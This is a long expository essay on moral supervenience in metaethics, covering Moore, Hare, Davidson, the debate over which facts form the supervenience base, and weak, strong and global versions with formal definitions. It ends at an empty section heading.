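# Global supervenience of the moral on the non-moral, and what it implies for physicalism

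## What it means for moral facts to supervene on other facts

Moral supervenience is the thesis that things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments mean and whether there are moral facts for them to describe. Philosophers have used it as a premise both for and against several theories of what morality is. In *What Is Normative Necessity* (2020), Gideon Rosen called it "the least controversial thesis in metaethics" but argued against one version of it.

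The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the thesis with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act were just like the first, with the same sum, the same method, the same trust from customers, the same use of the money, and all the same consequences in the short and long run, it seems that it could not be right. Someone who insisted that the second manager did nothing wrong would have to point to a difference, such as the client's consent. Most listeners would be baffled by the answer that there was no difference at all.

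The same reasoning applies to any act, from genocide to a minor insult: there can be no moral difference without some other difference. In general, A supervenes on B when there cannot be a difference in A without a difference in B. Here, the A-facts are the moral facts, and the B-facts, called the base, are the facts that have to match, whatever exactly they turn out to be.

The slogan requires a non-moral difference for every moral difference, but not the reverse, so two embezzlements can differ in many ways and both be wrong. It also doesn't specify which features of an act matter morally, or imply that embezzlement is wrong. Someone who sees nothing wrong with stealing from clients can fully accept moral supervenience, as long as they judge every exact duplicate of the theft the same way.

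### The word "cannot"

Most of the difficulty is in the word "cannot". Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, asked what it would mean to hold that two exactly similar things "cannot" differ in value. If it meant only that no two such things ever do differ, the claim would be trivially true if every valuable thing happened to be unique, because there would be no pairs to compare. The manager's case has the same problem. Probably no two embezzlements in history have matched in every detail, so a claim about actual pairs would be close to empty. The slogan must therefore also cover acts that nobody ever performed.

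Philosophers discuss such acts in terms of possible worlds. "I am walking my dog" describes a possibility but leaves almost everything else unsettled: whether I am wearing a jacket, how many stars the galaxy contains, whether the Turks captured Constantinople in 1453. A possible world is a possibility with every such question settled, so it includes the whole universe and its history. The actual world is one of many. Something is possible if it holds in at least one world and necessary if it holds in all of them. The "could" in question concerns how things might have been. It differs from the "could" that concerns evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* illustrates with "Mary cannot be in London (she would have called me)".

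Worlds differ in what exists and in which properties things have. A property is a way a thing can be, such as being round, being a theft or being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates how one set of properties can supervene on another with the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must share the original's shape, weight and arrangement of colours, so those properties supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Being the work of El Greco and having a certain price at Sotheby's do not supervene on them, because the copy can differ from the original in both. Whether the copy must be just as beautiful is more controversial.

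"Cannot" also comes in several strengths, depending on what rules the alternative out.

- Conceptual necessity comes from meanings. All bachelors are unmarried, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man.
- Natural-law necessity comes from the laws of nature. Nothing can travel faster than light, although a universe with other laws might have allowed it.
- Metaphysical necessity is truth in every possible world without restriction. Atoms of gold contain 79 protons. Nobody could have learned this from the meaning of the word, yet a substance whose atoms had some other number would not be gold in any world.
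- Normative necessity is what the basic moral principles guarantee. If one of those principles is that pain is bad, then it is normatively impossible for a state to be good just because it is painful.

Philosophers disagree over whether all of these are distinct. In a passage quoted in *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, Kit Fine traces necessity to three separate sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order. Rosen defines a truth as normatively necessary if it would have held no matter how the non-normative facts had been. Philosophers still dispute whether moral supervenience holds only with normative necessity or with full metaphysical necessity.

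People who accept the same supervenience claim can hold opposite views about what a mind is, because they can mean "cannot" in a stronger or weaker sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone in the philosophy of mind agrees that physical duplicates cannot differ mentally, including dualists who follow Descartes in holding that mind and body are separate substances. The dualists mean that the laws of nature rule out such a difference, while their opponents mean that it occurs in no possible world, whatever its laws.

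### A pattern without an explanation

The logical features of supervenience show how little the relation amounts to by itself. It is reflexive, meaning that every class of properties supervenes on itself. Trivially, there can be no moral difference without a moral difference. It is also transitive. If moral facts supervene on facts about people's minds, bodies and institutions, and those facts supervene on physical ones, then moral facts supervene on physical ones too, provided that the necessity involved has the same strength at each step.

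Supervenience is not always symmetric. The mental may supervene on the physical, but the physical does not supervene on the mental, since a washing machine and a paper bag are mentally alike (neither has a mind) but physically very different. In some cases the relation does hold in both directions. The area and radius of circles supervene on each other, because two circles that differ in one must also differ in the other.

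One fact can supervene on another without depending on it or holding because of it. A circle's area and radius supervene on each other, but they can't each fix the other. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, because the arithmetic can never differ, with or without a difference in the shirt. If "pain is bad" is true in every possible world, it supervenes on Sara's shirt too, and the thesis has real content only for moral facts that vary from world to world, like the wrongness of a particular manager's act.

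Some writers do describe supervenience as determination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* says that B determines A whenever sameness in B implies sameness in A. That definition is legitimate, but under it the shirt determines the arithmetic, so "determines" no longer has its everyday meaning.

A natural repair is to say that A depends on B when A supervenes on B and B does not supervene on A. Berker (2017) argues in *The Unity of Grounding* that this fails too. The set whose only member is Socrates presumably exists because Socrates exists, and not the other way round. Yet neither can exist without the other, so each supervenes on the other and the one-way test misses the dependence. Metaphysicians now tend to use "grounding" for the relation the test was meant to capture, a non-causal relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as when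 the manager's act is wrong in virtue of the breach of trust. Moral supervenience is a pattern of covariation, which still needs an explanation. Simon Blackburn, who used supervenience to argue against moral realism, wrote in 1984 that what is interesting about it "is the reason why it holds".

### Moore, Hare and Davidson

Henry Sidgwick stated a version of the thesis in *The Methods of Ethics*, before it was called supervenience. The most thorough early discussion is Moore's, which he wrote between 1914 and 1917 but did not publish until 1922.

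Moore thought that people who defend the objectivity of goodness or beauty really want value to be *intrinsic*, meaning that whether a thing has it, and in what degree, depends solely on the thing's own nature. It follows that anything exactly like a good thing must be equally good, even in a universe with quite different causal laws. This explains, he thought, why believers in objective value reject the theory that one type of human being is "better" than another just when evolution tends to increase its numbers. The theory makes betterness as objective as anything could be, but they dislike it as much as any subjective theory because the same type would have been worse under other circumstances or other natural laws.

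Moore compared goodness with the colour yellow. Any patch exactly like a yellow patch is yellow, whatever the laws of nature. But yellowness is part of the patch's nature, so a complete description of the patch would have to mention it, whereas a complete description of a good thing could leave out its goodness. So goodness depends only on a thing's nature without being part of that nature, and Moore could think of no other kind of predicate that behaves this way. He also could not say what sort of necessity ties goodness to a thing's nature. It was stronger than any causal law, and he could not see how to derive it from logic. He wrote of the precise meaning of this "must", "I must confess I don't know." Argument over the following century has largely been an attempt to explain this necessity.

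Moore's thesis is narrower than the modern one. He applied it to goodness and beauty, and suggested that right and wrong have only a fixed relation to some intrinsic value. He also compared things by their own natures alone. The bank manager's act is wrong partly because of what clients had come to expect, which is not part of the act's own nature, so Moore's formula does not cover the case.

The word "supervenience" first appeared in print, in roughly its present sense, in R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). Hare later recalled hearing it in Oxford in the 1940s but could not remember from whom. In the 1920s the biologist and philosopher Lloyd Morgan had used "supervene" in a nearly opposite sense, for the unpredictable appearance of properties additional to their base. In Hare's best-known example, one cannot call St Francis a good man and also maintain that another man, in exactly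 the same circumstances and behaving in exactly the same way, might have differed only in not being good. *Non-factualism and evaluative supervenience* (2024) credits Hare with the first systematic discussion of the phenomenon and with the charge that realists about value struggle to account for it.

Berker shows from Hare's text that Hare conflated two ideas. The first is covariation, which means that if two pictures are exactly alike, one cannot be good and the other not. The second is that a good thing is good *in virtue of* something. A driver who calls a car good for its speed and its stability on the road has given reasons and, to be consistent, must count the same features in favour of any other car that has them. One idea can hold without the other, as the example of Sara's shirt shows, and Berker concludes that Hare himself was never clear about which one defined "supervenience".

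Few philosophers used the word "supervenience" until Donald Davidson introduced it into the philosophy of mind in 1970. In *Mental Events*, he held that every mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He needed a looser relation between the two and chose supervenience, meaning that no two events could be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. He added that this relation does not entail reduction by law or definition. If it did, we could reduce moral properties to descriptive ones, and he thought there was "good reason to believe" that this cannot be done. Davidson therefore assumed that morality is irreducible and used that assumption to show that supervenience is a weak relation. Later writers have tried to argue in the opposite direction, from moral supervenience to reduction. His wording also helped to make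 covariation the standard definition of supervenience, though many readers went on treating covariation as if it were dependence.

### The parties, and what they argue over

Four positions recur in the debate.

- Naturalist realists hold that there are moral facts and that these are natural facts, of the general kind open to science or ordinary observation.
- Non-naturalists agree that there are moral facts but hold that moral properties are of their own kind and do not reduce to natural ones.
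- Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral properties.
- Error theorists hold that moral judgments do purport to describe moral facts, and that there are no such facts.

Expressivists and error theorists can accept a version of the thesis, because it can be read as a claim about moral judgments rather than moral properties. On that reading, anyone who judges two cases morally different while believing them alike in every non-moral respect is making a mistake. Hare's remarks about what one can and cannot say of St Francis already suggest this reading.

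Realists have more to explain. According to *Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024), recent metaethics has largely treated metaphysical supervenience as a fact that any theory should accommodate and, ideally, explain, and many philosophers think this is hardest for non-naturalists. If wrongness is a property of its own kind, it is puzzling that it can never vary independently of the non-moral facts. The error theorist J. L. Mackie raised a related worry in 1977. People call an act wrong *because* it is cruel, and Mackie asked what in the world this "because" refers to.

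Two larger claims, reduction and physicalism, depend on the outcome. Reduction is the claim that moral properties are nothing over and above base properties, as they would be if goodness were identical to pleasantness. Physicalism is the claim that everything, or everything of a stated kind, is physical or nothing over and above the physical. Both differ from naturalism in at least one sense of that word. For Rosen (2010), the metaphysical naturalist holds that non-normative, non-intentional facts ground every normative fact and every fact about what thoughts are about. This is a claim about what holds in virtue of what, not about covariation.

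Anyone who wants to get from the bank manager to either conclusion has five choices to make along the way.

1. The base. Which facts have to match before two acts count as alike? If the base is the natural facts, two managers could match completely and still differ because a god had commanded one of them to take the money. If the base is all the non-moral facts, the divine command is already in it.
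2. The unit of comparison. One can compare single acts and people, or compare whole possible worlds, which gives global supervenience. The manager's act drew on the trust of others and had effects years later. A comparison of acts has to bring those surroundings in, while a comparison of worlds includes them from the start.
3. The test. To try the thesis on a case, one changes a single fact in imagination, holds the others fixed as far as possible, and asks what else must change. Let the client consent to the withdrawal, for instance, and it is no longer obvious that the manager has betrayed anyone's trust.
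4. The strength of the necessity. A right act that duplicates the embezzlement might be ruled out by the meaning of "right", by what rightness is, or only by moral principles that could themselves have been different.
5. The further premises. Everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience, but whether supervenience is enough for reduction depends on what reduction takes, and on whether properties that never come apart in any world are thereby one property. An argument for physicalism needs, in addition, that the base facts are physical or supervene on physical facts, and some reason to think that whatever supervenes in this way is nothing over and above its base.

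## Choosing the facts on which morality is said to depend

The fewer facts a philosopher puts in the base, the stronger the claim. If any two acts with the same natural features must be morally alike, then so must any two acts that share both natural and supernatural features, but the reverse does not follow. A small base therefore makes the claim more open to counterexamples, though too large a base makes it trivial.

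### Natural facts

Most writers choose the natural facts. Michael Smith, in *Does the Evaluative Supervene on the Natural?* (2004), describes the supervenience of the evaluative on the natural as one of the few claims that nearly everyone who writes about value accepts. People who flout it supposedly show that they cannot use evaluative words competently. The choice also fits everyday moral argument, since an ordinary investigator could discover everything that people usually mention when they explain why the bank manager acted wrongly.

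*An alleged difficulty concerning moral properties* (Klagge 1984) gives the standard counterexample to the claim that the moral supervenes on the natural. It describes two possible worlds that contain spirits and match in every natural detail. A spirit betrays another in one world but stays loyal in the other. The betrayal leaves no trace in nature, so the worlds differ morally but not naturally.

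A defender has to say that spirits are impossible, not just that they don't exist, because the claim covers merely possible worlds too. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, considers whether gods could be ruled out in this way. Some theists hold that God exists in every possible world, with the same character in each. Such a God could never make one world morally different from another, so these theists can keep the natural base. Zeus is harder, since he would presumably exist in some worlds and not in others. McPherson can think of only one reason to call Zeus impossible, which is that a necessary God exists whose nature excludes him, and a naturalist can hardly use that reason.

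Supernatural facts could matter for ordinary people as well. Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, points out that a person's fate after death could affect what that person has reason to do now. Two worlds might be natural duplicates even though people have an afterlife in only one.

One could stretch the word "natural" to cover these cases. Philosophers already use it in several senses, such as whatever science can discover or whatever we cannot know without experience. The expressivist Allan Gibbard, as Atiq (2020) reports in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, includes even the properties of ghosts and gods in the base, provided that someone could observe them and an empirical science could include them. On that usage, Klagge's spirits are a problem for the claim only if nobody could detect them. But this saves the claim by enlarging the base, without showing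 that the original base was large enough. Narrowing the base to the purely physical makes matters worse, since the claim would then be true only if some form of physicalism were, as Roberts (2018) notes in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*.

### All the non-moral facts

The baffled listener in the bank manager's case would accept any further difference between the two acts, natural or not. That suggests putting every non-moral fact in the base, including any about spirits, gods and afterlives. Zangwill, in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, starts from a principle that favours this choice: if Caligula did something bad, some non-moral property made it bad, perhaps that he enjoyed causing pain for its own sake.

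"Non-moral" can mean either not moral or, more narrowly, not normative. Roberts distinguishes the two, and the class of non-normative facts is smaller because it also excludes facts about beauty, about justified belief and about what is in a person's interest. Suppose two companies each flood a valley, and only one valley was beautiful. That valley's beauty is a non-moral fact, but it is also a normative fact if beauty is a kind of value. Roberts thinks that most defenders of moral supervenience intend the base to include only non-normative facts.

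Neither reading avoids a counterexample by Nicholas Sturgeon that combines two theories. His *Doubts about the Supervenience of the Evaluative* (2009) prompted most of the recent work on the base.

1. Goodness is pleasantness. There is one property here, with two names.
2. Pleasantness is fundamental, so two worlds can differ in how much pleasantness they contain and in nothing else.

If goodness is a moral property and pleasantness is the same property, then pleasantness is a moral property too, and the non-moral base excludes it. Two worlds that differ only in pleasantness would then differ morally while matching in every non-moral respect.

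The case needs both theories. If pleasantness supervened on the workings of the brain, the two worlds would also contain different brains, and the non-moral base would include that difference. Few philosophers hold both theories, and Ridge concedes that the first may not be very plausible. But he replies that the meanings of the words do not rule it out, which is enough to challenge the view that competent speakers must accept supervenience on the non-normative.

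The hedonist in this example identifies goodness with pleasantness, which is the closest connection the two could have. The problem is the label "non-moral", because if pleasantness is goodness, then it is a moral property and is excluded from the base.

### Descriptive words

Including all the facts in the base, even the moral ones, would bring pleasantness back, but it would also make the supervenience claim trivially true.

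Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), tried to avoid this triviality by sorting words instead of properties. He classed predicates such as "is right", "is good" and "is virtuous" as evaluative, and predicates such as "is round", "is accelerating" and "is a badger" as descriptive. His base contains every property that a descriptive predicate picks out. "Pleasant" is presumably a descriptive word, so pleasantness belongs to the base even if "good" names the same property. The supervenience claim also looks substantial, since the two lists of words are different. Jackson used it as a premise in an argument that moral properties are themselves descriptive.

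In *Standing up for supervenience* (2024), Streumer defends the claim that worlds with exactly the same descriptive properties have exactly the same normative ones. Several philosophers have recently challenged this claim, but Streumer argues that rejecting it has much more implausible consequences than rejecting key premises of their challenges.

One objection to defining the base in terms of descriptive language, as Jackson does, is that our vocabulary may be too poor. Suppose that two kinds of suffering feel different in a way that no descriptive word can express, and that one is worse than the other. They would then differ in badness without differing in any way we could describe. Jackson's defenders could let the base include whatever an improved language might describe, but they would need a test for which of its new words were descriptive. Even for existing words, Jackson relies more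 or less on intuition to tell which are descriptive.

The other objection is that words may not divide into descriptive and evaluative ones. "Generous" and "cruel" seem to describe and evaluate at once, and philosophers dispute whether the two parts can be separated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some also hold that evaluation is something a speaker does with a whole utterance, not part of the meaning of single words. A guest who says that the music is loud may be complaining without using an evaluative word. If evaluation generally works like that, Jackson has no class of purely descriptive predicates to start from.

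### Leaving out who someone is

A base with no moral facts can still make supervenience trivial. Suppose it includes the property of being Fred in the actual world. Only Fred has that property, so anything that shares all his base properties is Fred. Fred cannot be both good and not good, so he never differs morally from anything that matches him. As Atiq points out, the law of non-contradiction would then guarantee supervenience, whatever the nature of morality. The same problem arises for whole worlds if the base includes the property of being this very world.

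Atiq's remedy is to admit only *repeatable* properties. A property is repeatable if, whenever something has it, something else could have had it. Being kind is repeatable, but being Fred is not. Atiq gives three reasons for thinking that philosophers have assumed this restriction all along, mostly without stating it.

- The usual thought experiments compare two things. We imagine that Fred and Bob come into existence at the same time, have the same experiences and dispositions, and do all the same things, and we find it inconceivable that only Fred is good. If being Fred were in the base, Fred and Bob would not match in the first place.
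- Simon Blackburn asked why no world could contain two things that match in their base properties although only one of them is good. His question makes sense only if two distinct things can match. Blackburn himself assumed some limit on the base for this reason but did not say what it was.
- Some metaphysicians, following David Lewis, hold that nobody exists in more than one possible world. If properties like being Fred were in the base, that theory and a little logic would explain supervenience completely, across worlds as well as within them. Non-naturalists, whom critics have pressed for an explanation for decades, could simply point to it. Nobody on either side has thought that the problem was so easy.

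These arguments show that the base must exclude some non-repeatable properties, enough for at least some distinct things to match. Atiq calls this requirement weak repeatability, and the requirement to exclude all of them strong repeatability. Atiq argues for the strong version on the grounds that keeping some and dropping others would be arbitrary, and that it is hard to find an example in which being a particular individual matters morally in itself. Even duties to oneself may not be an example. Atiq suggests that if I ought to look after myself, the reason may be that I am a person with interests that I know intimately, and other people can fit that description.

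Even strong repeatability does not amount to impartiality. Being a kicking of Fred is a repeatable property, because many acts could have it. The restriction therefore permits a principle on which kicking Fred is wrong and kicking Bob, his duplicate, is fine. Hare's requirement was stricter, since he did not allow proper names in moral principles.

The restriction also affects expressivists, who usually explain supervenience by saying that a judgment that violates it makes no sense. A person can want to treat Fred better than Bob simply for being Fred. Atiq argues that if moral judgments express motives like this one, then a judgment that favours Fred for no other reason is intelligible, even if it is objectionable. Atiq, an expressivist, concludes that repeatable supervenience is an ordinary moral truth, not a conceptual one.

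If facts about who someone is do not belong in the base, one might want to remove other irrelevant facts too. With a large base, supervenience allows the wrongness of the Rwandan genocide to depend on the position of an atom on Mars. McPherson agrees that ruling this out would be valuable but thinks a supervenience claim should not be expected to do so. Listing the relevant facts is part of moral theory, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would list different ones.

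### Relativism and the place of attitudes

Colin McGinn argues in *Morality, Relativism, and Supervenience* that supervenience refutes moral relativism. If moral properties supervene on the features of an act, nothing outside the act can make a moral difference. Relativists think that a community's attitudes, which lie outside the act, do make a difference, so causing the same pain can be bad in one society and acceptable in another. McGinn thinks we cannot give up supervenience, because we justify moral judgments by citing the facts of the case. For example, he holds that sticking a pin into someone is wrong because it hurts, whatever anybody thinks about pain.

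A reader replied in the comments that attitudes are natural facts. A relativist can include them in the supervenience base and say that moral facts supervene on attitudes, which supervene on further natural facts. Two societies that share those further facts also share their attitudes, and therefore the same things are right and wrong in both. McGinn accepted that attitudes are natural facts but answered that they are not intrinsic to the act, and that moral truths supervene on intrinsic facts.

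This answer leaves McGinn with a base as small as Moore's, which is too small for the bank manager's case, because the client's trust is not intrinsic to the act. Once the base includes facts about the client's state of mind, McGinn needs an argument for excluding the community's attitudes. He argues that brain surgery on people who approve of slavery would not change the moral facts. Many readers will agree, but then they are rejecting relativism because it treats the wrong facts as morally important, and that objection does not depend on supervenience.

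People who think that morality depends on attitudes can also leave the attitudes out of the base. Hare, who called a room nice, thought that other rooms would have been nice if his taste had been different. *Non-factualism and evaluative supervenience* compares that remark with the claim that kicking dogs would not be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it. Blackburn rejects the claim about dogs, although he is an expressivist. He says that when we imagine people who approve of kicking dogs, we judge them by our actual attitudes. If we judge every imagined case by the same attitudes, then two cases that match in everything except the attitudes of the people in them will always get the same verdict.

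### Sturgeon's doubt about neutral ground

McGinn and his critic each chose a base that suited what they already believed about morality. Sturgeon thinks that this happens throughout the debate. He accepts that the moral supervenes on the natural, but only because he is a naturalist who regards supernatural properties as impossible. A theist who thinks that God's wishes matter morally has no such reason and should reject the natural base. People who identify goodness with a fundamental kind of pleasantness should reject the non-moral base, and people who distrust the line between describing and evaluating should reject Jackson's. Sturgeon calls such reasons parochial and concludes that philosophers who seem to agree on supervenience accept different claims, each supported by its own theory.

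Sturgeon objects to using supervenience as an argument against rival theories, but he does not conclude that moral differences can occur on their own. A critic who says that non-naturalists cannot explain supervenience needs a version of it that non-naturalists have reason to accept. Roberts adds that, for Sturgeon, supervenience is true only trivially, when the base includes the moral properties and they supervene on themselves.

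Väyrynen's *Normative Appeals to the Natural* reaches a similar result about a stronger claim, that moral and other evaluative facts hold solely in virtue of natural facts, and that being natural is part of what makes those natural facts suited to this role. Philosophers of many schools accept this claim. Väyrynen argues that no adequate justification for it uses only premises they could all share, though he does not argue that the claim is false.

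### Attempts at a shared base

Ridge, who knew Sturgeon's argument from an unpublished draft, tried to answer it by combining two of the bases. On his formulation, two possible worlds cannot differ in their normative properties unless they differ in their non-normative or descriptive properties. He argues that nobody has grounds to reject both halves. In his view, the only reason to deny supervenience on the non-normative is a theory like the hedonist's, on which normative properties are descriptive, and anyone with that theory trivially accepts supervenience on the descriptive. Someone who rejects the idea of descriptive properties cannot hold such a theory, and so has no objection to the non-normative base.

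McPherson found a position that Ridge had overlooked. A naturalist can identify goodness with pleasantness and think that Jackson never said what makes a word descriptive. For Sturgeon's reason, such a naturalist rejects the non-normative base, and they also reject the descriptive base because they think it is ill-defined. Roberts agrees that Sturgeon's argument puts Ridge's proposal in doubt.

McPherson starts his own base from the non-naturalists' belief that moral properties are of their own kind. He calls a property *ethically involving* if it is a moral property of that sort, or if we cannot say what it is without mentioning such a property. The second condition covers artificial properties, such as the property of being either tall or evil. The base contains every property that is not ethically involving. Väyrynen (2016), in *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, adopts this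 base and shows how the different parties can accept it.

- Naturalists believe that no properties are ethically involving. Goodness is then in the base, along with everything else, and supervenience is trivially true.
- Non-naturalists believe that moral properties are ethically involving. For them the claim is substantial and says what most of them already think, that moral properties never vary independently of the rest.
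- Error theorists believe that nothing has any moral properties, so no two things ever differ in them.

McPherson's base also handles the earlier counterexamples. The loyalty of spirits belongs to it, and so does pleasantness if the hedonist is right.

A reviewer suggested to McPherson that two worlds might differ only in that one contained an essentially good being. McPherson answered that such a being must have certain dispositions, such as to help others and not to harm them, and that these are base properties. A world without the good being would therefore either lack those dispositions or contain another being who had them and was equally good. This is persuasive if one already thinks such dispositions guarantee goodness, but a philosopher who doubted supervenience could deny that they do.

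Someone might also complain that the definition is a trick, because it just joins the naturalist's claim to the non-naturalist's. McPherson replies that a person who cannot decide between naturalism and non-naturalism should still be confident that supervenience holds in this form. That seems right, but naturalists could not have denied the claim anyway, and the base may contain God's will as well as atoms. McPherson can therefore use the claim as he intended, to ask non-naturalists for an explanation, but nobody can use it to show that moral facts supervene on natural facts, let alone physical ones.

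An argument against non-naturalists may not need a base that every moral theory accepts. McPherson notes that nearly all non-naturalists, from Moore to Russ Shafer-Landau, accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, so their critics can start from that claim even if a hedonist would reject it.

### A rule for choosing

Anyone who argues from moral supervenience should specify the base at the start and use the same one throughout. The base must not include the moral facts by definition, because that would make the supervenience claim trivial. It must also include everything that could matter morally, such as a spirit's loyalty, a client's consent or, according to hedonism, pleasantness. McPherson's base contains goodness if naturalism is true, but it meets the first requirement because its definition leaves open whether goodness is included. For most purposes the repeatable non-moral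 facts are an adequate base, as long as nobody in the argument identifies a moral property with something fundamental.

The rule guards against the easy mistake of arguing for supervenience on one base and then drawing conclusions from supervenience on another. The bank manager's case supports supervenience only on a base that includes facts such as divine commands, since a listener might accept such a fact as the missing difference. Replacing that base with the natural facts requires a separate argument that supernatural differences are impossible or never matter morally.

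## Comparing single acts or whole worlds

Individual supervenience is the claim that any two acts or people with the same base properties are morally alike, and global supervenience is the claim that any two possible worlds with the same base facts are morally alike. Both claims come in several versions, some of which allow the kind of difference that the bank manager's case seemed to rule out.

### One world or many

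A stands for the moral properties and B for the base properties. (x, w) ≈B (y, v) means that x in world w has exactly the same base properties as y in world v, and ≈A is the same relation for moral properties. ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "in", and → means "if … then". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes two definitions of supervenience from Jaegwon Kim.

- Weak individual supervenience: within any one world, things with the same base properties have the same moral properties. ∀w ∀x, y ∈ w: (x, w) ≈B (y, w) → (x, w) ≈A (y, w).
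- Strong individual supervenience: things with the same base properties have the same moral properties, whether they are in the same world or in different ones. ∀w, v ∀x ∈ w ∀y ∈ v: (x, w) ≈B (y, v) → (x, w) ≈A (y, v).

Two imaginary worlds from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate the difference between weak and strong supervenience. In the utilitarian world, acts are right exactly when they maximise happiness. In the Kantian world, they are right exactly when they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Suppose a lie that spares a widow some grief maximises happiness but fails Kant's test. This lie and all its duplicates are right in the utilitarian world and wrong in the Kantian world. Matching lies within each world have the same moral status, so the pair of worlds is compatible with weak supervenience.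 It is incompatible with strong supervenience, because a lie in one world matches a lie in the other but differs from it morally.

Weak supervenience therefore implies only that no duplicate of the bank manager's embezzlement *in the same world* is right. If that world contains no duplicate, weak supervenience implies nothing about the embezzlement. In either case, it allows a duplicate in another world to be right.

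Hare nevertheless said in 1984 that he had meant only the weak form. Anyone who accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one has to explain what keeps each world uniform while letting worlds differ from one another. This is sometimes easy to explain. Within one world, two speakers who assert the same propositions have either both said something true or both failed to, but those propositions can be false in another world. Moyer (2008), in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, gives the example of being the tallest person in the world. Two people of the same height in one world are either both the tallest or both not, but someone of that height could be the tallest in one world and not in another. In both examples, the difference between worlds comes from a fact about the whole world, such as the height of its tallest inhabitant. For Hare, the corresponding fact would presumably be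 which moral principle holds in a world, and it is much less obvious what could make different principles hold in different worlds. Blackburn's argument against moral realism starts from this demand for an explanation.

Many authors use a different wording of the strong form. Necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, it has some base property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. With □ for "necessarily", ∃ for "there is" and ∧ for "and", this becomes:

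□∀x ∀F ∈ A [Fx → ∃G ∈ B (Gx ∧ □∀y (Gy → Fy))]

Deleting the inner □ gives the weak form. This wording is slightly stronger than the definitions above, because it requires a single base property to guarantee the moral one. Suppose people are good exactly when they are both kind and honest, and the base contains kindness and honesty but not the property of being both. People who match in both respects are then equally good, yet no single property in the base guarantees goodness. The two wordings are equivalent if the base also contains every property that can be built from its members, an assumption that matters in arguments for reduction.

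### Identical words, one broken promise

A base of only intrinsic properties, like Moore's, leaves out facts that right and wrong depend on. Suppose two colleagues each say "Maria is leaving in June" in the same voice and at the same volume. One had promised Maria not to tell anyone, and the other had made no promise. The utterances are duplicates as sounds, but only the first breaks a promise. If breaking the promise makes that utterance wrong, both weak and strong supervenience on an intrinsic base are false, since the two utterances can occur in the same world.

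One repair is to include relational properties in the base, such as being said by someone who had promised to keep it secret. The utterances then no longer match. Kim recommended this for similar cases in the philosophy of mind, where what a person is thinking about can apparently depend on things outside the person's head.

The other repair is to compare whole worlds. In its simplest form, global supervenience is the claim that any two worlds with the same distribution of base properties have the same distribution of moral properties:

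∀w, v: w ≈B v → w ≈A v

Here ≈ means that two worlds have the same overall distribution of the relevant properties. The promise is now part of what has to match, and nobody has to work out in advance which of an act's surroundings matter.

But comparing whole worlds also requires relations in the base. In *On the Utility of Global Supervenience*, Pérez Otero (1998) describes a world in which a blue object lies between two green ones, and a second world with duplicates of all three objects, in which one of the green ones is in the middle. If the base contains only intrinsic properties, the two worlds match, although only the first has something lying between two green objects. Similarly, a complete list of promises and utterances, each described only by its intrinsic properties, would leave open which promisor made which utterance, and so which promises anyone had broken.

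A base can also contain too many properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* points out that if the base includes the property of inhabiting a world with a particular complete physical profile, two individuals match only when their entire worlds match physically. A claim about individuals then amounts to a claim about worlds. As a middle option, Terence Horgan proposed comparing regions of space and time large enough to include the relevant context. For the embezzlement, the region would include the manager, the clients and all the consequences.

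### What "the same distribution" means

It is not obvious when two worlds have the same distribution of a set of properties. Kim's original 1984 definition required each individual to have the same properties in both worlds, which makes no sense for worlds with different inhabitants. Leuenberger (2009) illustrates the problem in *What Is Global Supervenience?* with two worlds, one containing a red cube and a blue sphere, the other a blue cube and a red sphere. If the objects are paired by shape, the worlds match in shape but not in colour, and if they are paired by colour, the reverse is true.

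Philosophers now make the pairing explicit with a one-to-one mapping, which pairs each thing in one world with exactly one thing in the other, with nothing left over. The mapping preserves a property if each thing has that property if and only if its partner does. It preserves a relation if any things stand in that relation if and only if their partners do. Two worlds have the same distribution of base properties when at least one mapping between them preserves the whole base. In *Global Supervenience and Identity across Times and Worlds*, Sider (1999) says that things paired by such a mapping share a "world perspective", so if one of them lives next door to a thief in a world with fifteen thieves, the other does too.

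With mappings in hand, the simple global claim splits into three.

- Weak global supervenience: if some mapping between two worlds preserves the base, then some mapping between them, possibly a different one, preserves the moral properties.
- Intermediate global supervenience: if some mapping between two worlds preserves the base, then at least one mapping preserves both the base and the moral properties.
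- Strong global supervenience: every mapping between two worlds that preserves the base also preserves the moral properties.

In symbols, let Pres(f, X) mean that the mapping f preserves everything in X. For all worlds w and v, with f and g ranging over the mappings between them:

- Weak: ∃f Pres(f, B) → ∃g Pres(g, A)
- Intermediate: ∃f Pres(f, B) → ∃g [Pres(g, B) ∧ Pres(g, A)]
- Strong: ∀f [Pres(f, B) → Pres(f, A)]

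The strong form implies the intermediate form, which implies the weak one.

Weak global supervenience is a very weak condition. In an example adapted from one that Sider credits to Phillip Bricker, two worlds each contain one generous person and one mean person. Only the generous person is good in the first world, and only the mean person is good in the second. One mapping between the worlds pairs the generous people and preserves the base, and another pairs the good people and preserves goodness, so weak global supervenience permits both worlds. In this case it requires only that they contain the same number of good people. Intermediate global supervenience does not permit both, because no single mapping preserves generosity and goodness together.

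### Three people exactly alike

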